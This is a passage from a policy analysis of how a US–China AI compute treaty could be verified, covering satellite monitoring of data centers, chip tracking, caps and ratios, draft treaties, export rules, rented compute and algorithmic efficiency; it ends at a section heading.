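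Horinger is the most relevant example for a treaty, since it's a Chinese company's site in China with Chinese chips. From satellite images, company disclosures and local announcements, Epoch AI followed the construction building by building:

| Date | What Epoch AI observed or inferred | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers begin clearing land | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 operating, with fans turning on its cooling towers | 19,000 |
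| May 2026 | Building 4 operating, with fans turning and cars parked outside | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 operating, with fans turning | 81,000 |

Only seven high-resolution images of the site were available by August 2026. They were enough to distinguish the parts of the campus with cooling suited to AI from a northern section without it. They also gave plenty of warning, because the first building opened 20 months after the land was cleared. A government that photographed the site every three months would have had six chances to notice the construction before the building opened.

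If China declared chips at Horinger, the United States could use this estimate as a rough check. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure is between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. A declaration of 30,000 would look suspicious, but one of 65,000 would not, even if China actually had 81,000 there.

Researchers know much less about other Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's map still shows mostly American ones. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. Many may never have opened. But if the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 had been spread evenly over 250 sites, each would have held about 8,000. With Huawei's present chips, such a site would draw about 17 megawatts, close to the size at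 which satellites might miss it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well images could verify companies' claims. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structure of a data center in Ajman was complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and part of the building still had no steel in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, but photographs from a hired airplane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

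In both cases, the researchers already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even large ones may look like other industrial buildings. The images work best for tracking construction at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. They can't show what is inside a finished building, and clouds often block the view. Thermal images may help because they show heat from roofs and cooling equipment. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at 3.5-meter resolution, but nobody has yet shown how well this works for data centers.

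Money would not be the main obstacle for a large state. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million at that price. Free European images with 10-meter resolution already show cleared land and new buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a team of satellite analysts for checking nuclear sites, and an AI treaty could have one too.

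### Following chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should put more effort into following chips than into finding data centers, and not only because new chips come from so few factories. They give two other reasons:

- Data centers that matter may be too small to find. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and developers could combine many such sites for one training run.
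- Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. It accounted for less than 20 percent of their power use in the 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, and some of the others run classified government networks. Inspectors who visited all of them would mostly find ordinary computers, and governments would resist.

They conclude that an agreement would benefit from doing both, and that searching for data centers might be enough if nobody had a strong reason to cheat.

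The case for tracking chips from the factory is strong for new chips but weaker for the millions already sold, which the records would not include. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing chips when an agreement begins, so inspectors would need to search only for the rest. If every later chip went straight into a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips wore out. This would work only if inspectors could count the output of every chip factory, including those in China.

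Tracking chips requires the consent of the country that has them, which could withdraw it at any time. Satellite imaging doesn't require consent, so the United States and China could keep photographing each other's data centers if the treaty broke down. Images can also show that a registry is false, which inspectors can't establish from the registry alone. Searching for buildings is therefore worthwhile even if it finds only large sites.

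Small hidden sites are also less of a problem for a limit on total compute than for a ban on large training runs. One site with 5,000 H100s hardly changes the balance between two countries that have millions. A state would need many such sites to gain a meaningful advantage, and inspectors would need to find only one to prove that it was cheating. Suppose each site has a 3 percent chance of being discovered in a year, through satellite images, informants or records. Inspectors would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site that year if there were 100, and a 31 percent chance if there were 12.

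Those numbers are less reassuring about China than about the United States. If each hidden site held 10,000 H100-equivalents, 12 of them would add about 10 percent to the compute Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. It would take 157 sites to add the same proportion to what American companies owned. The calculation also assumes that discoveries are independent. A state that had kept one site secret would probably be good at keeping others secret, although an informant who knew about one might know about several.

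The balance and the search would work better together. Suppose that factory records showed 300,000 H100-equivalents missing from China's declarations. The missing chips would draw about 260 megawatts if they were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and about 630 if they were like the Ascends at Horinger. Inspectors could then look for that much unexplained data center capacity, at one large site or across many small ones. To check suspicious buildings, they would need a treaty right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such inspections.

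## Caps, ratios and freezes

How accurately inspectors must count chips depends on what a treaty limits. Suppose that the United States holds 16 million H100-equivalents and China holds 2 million, which are round versions of the estimates for the end of 2025 with smuggled chips included. The two countries could agree on any of these limits, or combine several:

| Limit | Effect on stocks of 16 million and 2 million | What inspectors need to know |
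|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 4 million | The United States destroys 12 million; China may add 2 million | Whether either total is above 4 million |
| Fixed ratio of 8 to 1 | Both may grow if they grow at the same rate | Both totals, all the time |
| Halt to production | Both stay the same, then shrink as chips wear out | Whether anyone is still making AI chips |
| Cut by half | 8 million and 1 million | Both starting totals, and which chips the owners destroyed |
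| Gathering chips into monitored sites | None | Where the chips are |

An equal ceiling is the easiest of these limits to check for a country well below it. If the ceiling were 4 million, China's stock could be 50 percent larger than estimated and still be a million below it. But the United States would have to destroy three-quarters of its chips to comply. A ceiling of 16 million would let American companies keep their chips, but it would be years before it restrained China. Even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would need until about 2030 to supply that many.

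A fixed ratio does not slow a race unless the treaty also sets a ceiling, because both countries could double their stocks every year and still maintain a ratio of 8 to 1. Hidden chips also change the ratio more when the country with the smaller stock hides them. If China hid 500,000 H100-equivalents, the true ratio would be 6.4 to 1, compared with 8.25 to 1 if the United States hid the same number.

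The two governments could halt chip production without agreeing on how many chips either has. Koopmanschap and Barten think a halt is feasible because only a handful of chip factories, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of lithography machines would have to stop. They treat it as the fallback if tracking new chips fails. They think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is impractical today, and that even a smaller one would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

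A country that stops producing chips can still use the ones it has. *AI Breakout Time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, calls for controls on existing chips too, because an owner with more chips can train larger models and progress faster. Stopping data center construction would do even less. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, want governments to prohibit superintelligence but oppose a ban on new American data centers, partly because people could still build dangerous AI despite one.

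A treaty could also limit annual production, which in the long run works like a ceiling on the stock. If a country makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year and chips last five years, its stock will settle at 5 million, whether it started with 16 million or 2 million. Equal production quotas would therefore bring the two countries to equal stocks over several years, and the United States would object to them for the same reason it would object to an equal ceiling.

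### The draft treaties

Few published proposals would limit the stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and recorded none as capping the chips a country may hold. Two include caps on chip production, and one would gather chips into monitored sites.

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would gather chips, also provides for a production cap. Its main limit is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The chip controls exist mainly to enforce these rules.

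Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, and update it at least every 90 days. Each facility would have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with international flights, and inspectors could ask a country to use fewer sites if it had too many to monitor.

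Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft's commentary suggests that a treaty could instead set staggered deadlines, with countries declaring sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. Staggering would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give cheaters more time to hide chips.

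Before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, a country would have to give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. The data center in an earlier example, which has 10,000 chips and replaces 500 a year, could handle its repairs with a regular shipment of about 19 chips every two weeks. Any unannounced move would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that the chips went somewhere forbidden.

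The draft would control production from the factories that make processors and memory until a chip is installed. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. Countries in the agreement could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to outsiders would be denied by default. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can add to a country's stock for much longer than a shipment of chips can.

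The draft would also let the two governments limit how many AI chips are made each year. The limit would allow owners to replace worn-out chips and expand modestly, so production would have to fall steeply. This optional power is the closest the draft comes to a limit on total compute.

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. The council could act only by consensus, including when approving short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Unless another article overrides this, each government could block inspections on its own territory, where the other would most want to inspect.

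In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest a way around the problem of Taiwan's status: an arrangement for its chip factories similar to the one for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a limit on training runs and mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling. Production quotas would be a central part of its system, with governments dividing a global limit among their manufacturers. Its precedents include the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled drugs and the quotas set by OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. OPEC is a mixed precedent because its members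 have often pumped more than their quotas. Governments could adjust the chip quotas as stockpiles grew, and export authorities could limit how many chips each buyer purchased. Buyer limits would affect the stock more directly, but a country could still increase its total by having more buyers.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies on requiring developers to get permission. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list its measures as approval before training, licenses for developers, switches that can disable chips, and a registry of chip locations, with no cap on production. Miotti also co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft whose "compute cap" is a ban on developing AI systems above a set level of compute, so a country could comply while buying as many chips as it liked.

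| Proposal | Training runs | New chips | Chips already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Tracked; annual limit optional | Declared and gathered, with no ceiling |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Halted above a threshold | Quotas | Tracked |
| *A Narrow Path* | Need approval | No cap | Registered |

These proposals aim mainly to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model, so a limit on training is the natural choice. A treaty to slow a race could use their registers and inspections, but negotiators would have to add a limit on total compute.

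### Export rules that work as ratios

American export policy comes closer to limiting one country's compute relative to another's, although China has not agreed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. A seller has to certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples of the chips before export.

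The two numbers in this rule come from the seller's own shipping records, so the government doesn't need to estimate China's stock. But because the rule doesn't account for that stock, it doesn't control the ratio of total compute. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, told Reuters that the rule would allow about 2 million chips like the H200 into China. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so those sales would double a Chinese stock of 2 million H100-equivalents. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 8:1 to 4:1, even though the seller had kept to the rule's 2:1 ratio.

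The rule also sets a separate limit for each product. American purchases of newer Blackwell chips do not raise the limit on H200s, and a seller with two qualifying products would have two limits. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that the caps might be difficult to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also considers the license terms hard to audit. The limit did not matter much at first, because Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China by April.

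AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes controlling the ratio of American to Chinese total compute. It estimates the current American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1, which would leave room for some exports. It also proposes selling China only chips about as good as the ones Chinese companies can make in quantity.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version. According to AI Frontiers, he would allow exports only while American data centers have at least ten times as much AI compute as China's.

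With 16 million H100-equivalents in the United States, the threshold for China would be 1.6 million. If officials counted only legal imports and Huawei's chips, they would find about 1.16 million in China and could approve another 440,000. If they also counted smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers, they would find about 2 million and approve none. The decision would depend on which chips count and on the least certain part of the estimate.

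Moolenaar suggests that intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that a mistake would affect a year of sales and several years of chip use. It notes that the Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. If all the chips were Ascend 910Cs, the difference would be up to 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 440,000 that officials might otherwise have approved.

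The 10 to 1 rule would also permit a great deal of growth. If the American stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, to 41.6 million, the threshold for China would rise to about 4.2 million, and China could double its stock without triggering a halt to American sales. If supply from Huawei and smugglers pushed the ratio below 10 to 1, the United States would stop its own exports, but the rule would give it no other way to restore the ratio.

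### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival powers have agreed to a ratio before. In February 1922, five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and aircraft carriers by weight:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
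| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Unlike the export proposals, the treaty combined its ratio with absolute ceilings. It also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and the signatories mostly stopped building capital ships for ten years. Tonnage was measured as "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. The treaty named the ships to be scrapped, and the countries scrapped dozens. They also agreed to notify one another of replacements. They used no inspectors, since a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard and is hard to hide.

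Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. It accepted 60 percent in return for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators, so Washington knew Japan would settle for 60. Japan's agreement suggests that a weaker country may accept a lower limit if it gets something else it values. For China, that could be relief from export controls, but the US Trade Representative has ruled out negotiating over controls tied to national security.

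The treaty ended the race in battleships, and the navies competed in cruisers instead. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, so the leading navies built cruisers close to that size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan signed another treaty in London that limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more, but without inspectors nobody could prove it at the time.

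The United States and Japan also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. In the Second World War, carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, whose limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start.

A compute treaty would face the same problem with its unit, because a country whose H100-equivalents were fixed could still buy chips with faster memory, much as the navies bought cruisers. The treaty would also have to account for replacements much more often, since AI chips last perhaps three to six years, whereas the naval treaty generally let a country replace a capital ship after 20.

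### How hidden chips undermine a deep cut

Suppose that a treaty aims to leave a country with 10 percent of its chips, and that the country hides another 5 percent of its original stock. It ends up with 15 percent, half as much again as the treaty intended. More generally, if r is the share the treaty allows and h is the share that inspectors miss, the country keeps r + h, and it exceeds its limit by h ÷ r. The same 5 percent matters more as the cut gets deeper:

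| Share of the original stock allowed | Share actually kept | Amount above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 6% | 500% |

The calculation assumes that negotiators know the original total and that the country keeps its full allowance as well as the hidden chips. If negotiators applied the cut only to declared chips, the country in the first example would keep 9.5 percent (10 percent of the declared 95 percent) plus the hidden 5 percent, or 14.5 percent of the original total.

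The effect of hidden chips on the balance depends on which country hides them. If both countries cut their stocks to 10 percent, the United States would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents and China 200,000. If China hid 5 percent of its original stock, it would have 300,000, and the U.S. advantage would fall from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. If the United States hid 5 percent of its own, its advantage would rise to 12 to 1.

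Inspectors might miss more than five percent. Suppose they found none of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China. If China cut its other 1.34 million by 90 percent, to 134,000, it would still have about 794,000, and the ratio would be 2 to 1. With a 50 percent cut, the ratio would be about 6 to 1. A treaty could therefore start with a modest cut and deepen it only as inspectors accounted for more of the missing chips.

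In a race between states, hidden chips matter less when the declared stock is large or growing, because their share of the total matters more than their number. Scher and colleagues argue that new production does not make finding old chips any less important, because risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. That is right when the goal is to prevent forbidden training, since a hidden cluster of a given size could train the same model however many chips the rest of the world had.

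Because chips wear out, a country that hid some at the start of an agreement could use them for only a few years if inspectors tracked every new chip. But without limits on production, a halved stock could recover within nine months.

### Why each side might refuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would give up the American lead in AI. Even a cut of the same percentage on both sides would take more chips from the United States. If both countries destroyed half their chips, the ratio would stay at 8 to 1, but the American lead would fall from 14 million H100-equivalents to 7 million. Under the scaling laws, the ratio may matter more for training large models, but the number of chips matters for running AI workers, and the United States would give up eight times as much capacity as China.

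Salib expects China to object that a ratio or a halt would make its second place official. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue instead, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, that China wants AI arms control because it is behind. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because American courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China would then speed up while its rivals slowed down.

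Salib has in mind a limit that China would have to obey, while Dodge and Hochberg have in mind one that it would break. They therefore disagree largely about whether inspectors could catch China cheating and whether anyone would act if they did.

Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change in anything inspectors could count. This is a strong objection to rules about how countries use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on total compute, because inspectors would count the chips whatever they were doing. The article also claims that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but it does not discuss counting chips at declared sites. Dodge and Hochberg say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim and that they edited it.

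A treaty can also fail because governments don't respond to violations they know about. The victors of the First World War knew that Germany was violating the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, but they lacked the political will to respond, so better inspections would not have helped. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but that record concerns detection and gives little evidence of how governments respond afterwards. A compute treaty would need both good inspections and governments willing to respond to violations, which might mean accepting a costly new build-up.

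Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access rather than pursue a treaty. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Their policy also requires verification, since a government that wants to keep chips out of China must know where the chips go. They cite smuggling through Singapore as evidence that enforcement is weak. They would also extend controls to chips already sold abroad, which would require much the same records as a treaty registry.

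Scher and colleagues answer the charge of naivety by assuming that the United States and China will suspect each other of hiding chips. Under their draft, both governments would keep gathering intelligence and could use it to check each other's declarations. Scher and colleagues admit that a secret state project could still defeat the agreement, and that leaders might have to weigh that danger against the danger of withdrawing and racing.

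They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They do not think a lead of that length justifies the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system, which would threaten both countries whoever built it. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, but their argument will persuade only governments that take the risk about as seriously. A government that thought the chance was negligible would see only the losses, including income from chips it could no longer use. They accept that the political will does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with less burdensome transparency measures.

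### Whether gathered chips become targets

Gathering chips into fewer places makes them easier to inspect and to attack. Scher and colleagues consider the ease of attack an advantage, because they expect that countries will be less likely to break the agreement if others could more easily disable their chips. They do not require data centers to be far from cities, because they think the other parties could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

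In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers. The paper recommends building data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people.

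Such a threat can deter only if rivals can tell an ordinary data center from the start of a bid for dominance. A chip count would help by showing a sudden build-up. But the threat could weaken crisis stability, because a government that expects an attack on its chips may strike first.

This danger may be smaller than it was with missiles. Destroying a rival's missiles on the ground reduced its ability to hit back, but destroying a nuclear power's data centers would leave its missiles and submarines untouched, so the attacker would still have to fear retaliation. Sabotage through a computer network is more tempting than a physical attack, since leaders might believe they could deny it or that it would not start a war.

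A production halt would make an attack on a country's chips more rewarding because the loss would be permanent. Without a halt, the country's factories could replace the destroyed chips within months. A treaty could reduce the incentive to attack by letting a country that had been attacked build replacements.

China's smaller stock would also be easier to destroy. If both countries kept their chips at sites the size of Huawei's in Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents each, China would need about 25 sites for 2 million, and the United States nearly 200 for 16 million. At sites of a million each, China would have two and the United States 16. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to resist concentrating its chips, particularly at very large sites.

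Gathering chips would add less to this danger than it may seem, because the largest sites are already visible. Epoch AI has mapped an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute from public sources, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Since Scher and colleagues would let large data centers stay where they are, the chips that moved would mostly come from small sites. Small sites are the hardest for an enemy to find, which is also why a cheater would hide chips there.

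The two governments could compromise by limiting the size of each site as well as the number of sites. If no site could hold more than 5 percent of a country's chips, the country would need at least 20, and an attacker would have to destroy 10 of them to remove half its compute. Inspectors making ten inspections a quarter could still visit each of the 20 sites twice a year.

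## Rented chips, better algorithms and the meaning of a fixed total

Even if inspectors count every chip correctly, the two governments could still misjudge the balance between them. Companies can rent chips in other countries, so a national total may leave out compute that the country's firms use. Researchers also keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations, so a fixed stock of chips can do more each year.

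### How much Chinese firms rent

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them abroad. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips come to about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese customers have also reserved compute in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, which is about as long as the chips are likely to last.

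Buying chips was much slower. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The high figure starts from the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and removing what American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million. After sorting through the unidentified owners, King arrived at 9 million. That figure covers the whole rental market, including chips that customers elsewhere already use, so it is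 an upper limit on what Chinese firms could rent, not a likely amount.

The low figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. ChinaTalk separately estimated about 1 million. Either figure would add more than half to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies legally own. King's 670,000 does not overlap with the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China, because Epoch AI left out chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely.

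### Location, owner and user

A treaty could assign each chip to the country where it is located, the country of the company that owns it, or the country of the company that uses it. Suppose American companies own 16 million H100-equivalents, with 15 million in the United States and 1 million in Malaysia. Chinese companies own 2 million, all in China, and rent the 1 million in Malaysia.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Malaysia | American total divided by Chinese |
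|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15 million | 2 million | 1 million | 7.5 |
| Owner | 16 million | 2 million | 0 | 8 |
| User | 15 million | 3 million | 0 | 5 |

If the treaty limited China to 2.5 million, China would comply under the first two rules and exceed the limit under the last. Inspectors would find the same chips in the same buildings under any of the rules.

Location is the easiest of the three to check, because inspectors only have to find the chip. But either country could get around a limit on chips in its territory by building data centers in a country outside the treaty.

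Counting by owner would close that gap, although company structures can hide who the owner is. Asia Times describes the case of Aivres, a California server maker that used to be the American arm of the Chinese company Inspur. The US government put Inspur on its export blacklist in 2023, but not Aivres. The New York Times found that Aivres later exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia for use by ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Inspur reportedly held 33 percent of Aivres by late 2025, while the US rule that extends the blacklist to affiliates applies only from 50 percent ownership. A treaty would need its own ownership threshold, and companies would arrange their shareholdings to stay below it.

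Even a perfect record of owners would miss Tencent's deal in Japan, where the chips' owner is neither American nor Chinese. Only a count by user would include them, but that count would also be the hardest to keep accurate, because customers change and one company can rent chips on behalf of another.

Rented chips are also worth less to a state than chips it owns, because the owner can end the service or be ordered to by its own government. A military would have good reason to keep its most sensitive work off a rival's hardware, though the Carnegie Endowment reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services. A treaty could count chips by owner and require cloud companies to report when the other party's firms rent large amounts of compute, so that each government could judge how much the rented compute was worth.

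### The November 2026 rule

The United States has tried all three ways of counting in its export policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted chips by location. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule would have limited most countries outside a group of close allies to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027. Cloud companies vetted by the US government could have built data centers in those countries without counting against the limit. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

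A 2023 regulation instead applies based on who owns the buyer. Sellers need a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security released on November 16, 2026, requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban.

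Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that compute becomes significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips. An operator could stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over many unconnected sites, but 670,000 H100-equivalents would require about 880 sites.

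The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts for users, does not require a license.

Lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. It now says that its 2023 regulation covered such services all along, which would make years of past rentals illegal, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*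 (2026). If a court rejected that reading, the rule might not survive without a new law.

The bill that the bureau supported is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of controlled chips when that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had still not passed it in late November, when *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described it as House-passed. It is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported as cleared for the annual defense package, and it will lapse if the Senate does not act before the new Congress meets in January. Congress could still restrict remote access through one of those three, the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Lau and colleagues, its revised form would permanently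 ban remote Chinese access to the most advanced chips.

The November rule was designed to deny compute to China, not to support a treaty, but it requires data centers to investigate who ultimately owns their customers. Inspectors counting compute by user would need those records. Host governments are starting to ask for information too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

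### What a fixed stock can do over time

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then after t years C chips can do what C × aᵗ chips could do at the start. Researchers call this larger number effective compute.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a threefold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate excludes methods that developers apply after a model has learned from text, such as rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. Including them could give a higher rate, and some estimates are about sixfold a year.

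Estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year compare the compute the first developer used to reach a capability with the compute followers need to match it later. Followers have an easier task because they know the capability is achievable, can read what others have published, and can train on the leading model's answers. The estimates also depend on the choice of test, since a small model can do well on a popular benchmark without matching the original on other tasks.

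| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after 1 year (start = 1) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 27 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 216 | 15 months |
| 16-fold, catching up | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 10 months |
| 60-fold, catching up | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 7 months |

The rows for catching up show how fast followers can repeat what a leader has already done, not how fast the best models would improve under a ceiling. Those rates probably cannot last long, because after three years at 60-fold a year, a single H100 could do a job that once took 216,000.

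Even the slowest rate in the table would weaken a freeze. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 7.8-fold a year, or nearly three doublings. Freezing the stock would leave about 1.6 doublings a year. Under the scaling laws, each doubling brings a roughly similar improvement, so frontier models would keep improving at about half the present pace. Progress might slow further, since researchers would have fewer chips for testing ideas than without a freeze.

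If both countries used the same algorithms, the ratio of their effective compute would not change. But suppose the United States has 16 million H100-equivalents and improves its algorithms threefold a year, while China has 2 million and improves its algorithms sixfold a year. After three years, each would have as much effective compute as 432 million H100-equivalents running the algorithms they started with. Inspectors counting chips would still report a ratio of 8 to 1. Such a difference in algorithmic progress would be hard to sustain because algorithms can be copied, but two governments in a race would have strong reasons to keep their best methods secret.

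The rates for catching up show how long an advantage in chips lasts in any one capability. If the leader has R times as many chips and both countries put the same share of them into a training run of the same length, the follower can match the leader's model after:

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(a)

An 8 to 1 advantage in compute equals about nine months of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, six months at 60-fold and almost two years at threefold. A treaty that fixed the ratio at 8 to 1 might therefore preserve a lead of less than a year in what the best models can do. The country with more compute could still run eight times as many copies, at least if both countries ran equally efficient models.

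### Lowering the ceiling

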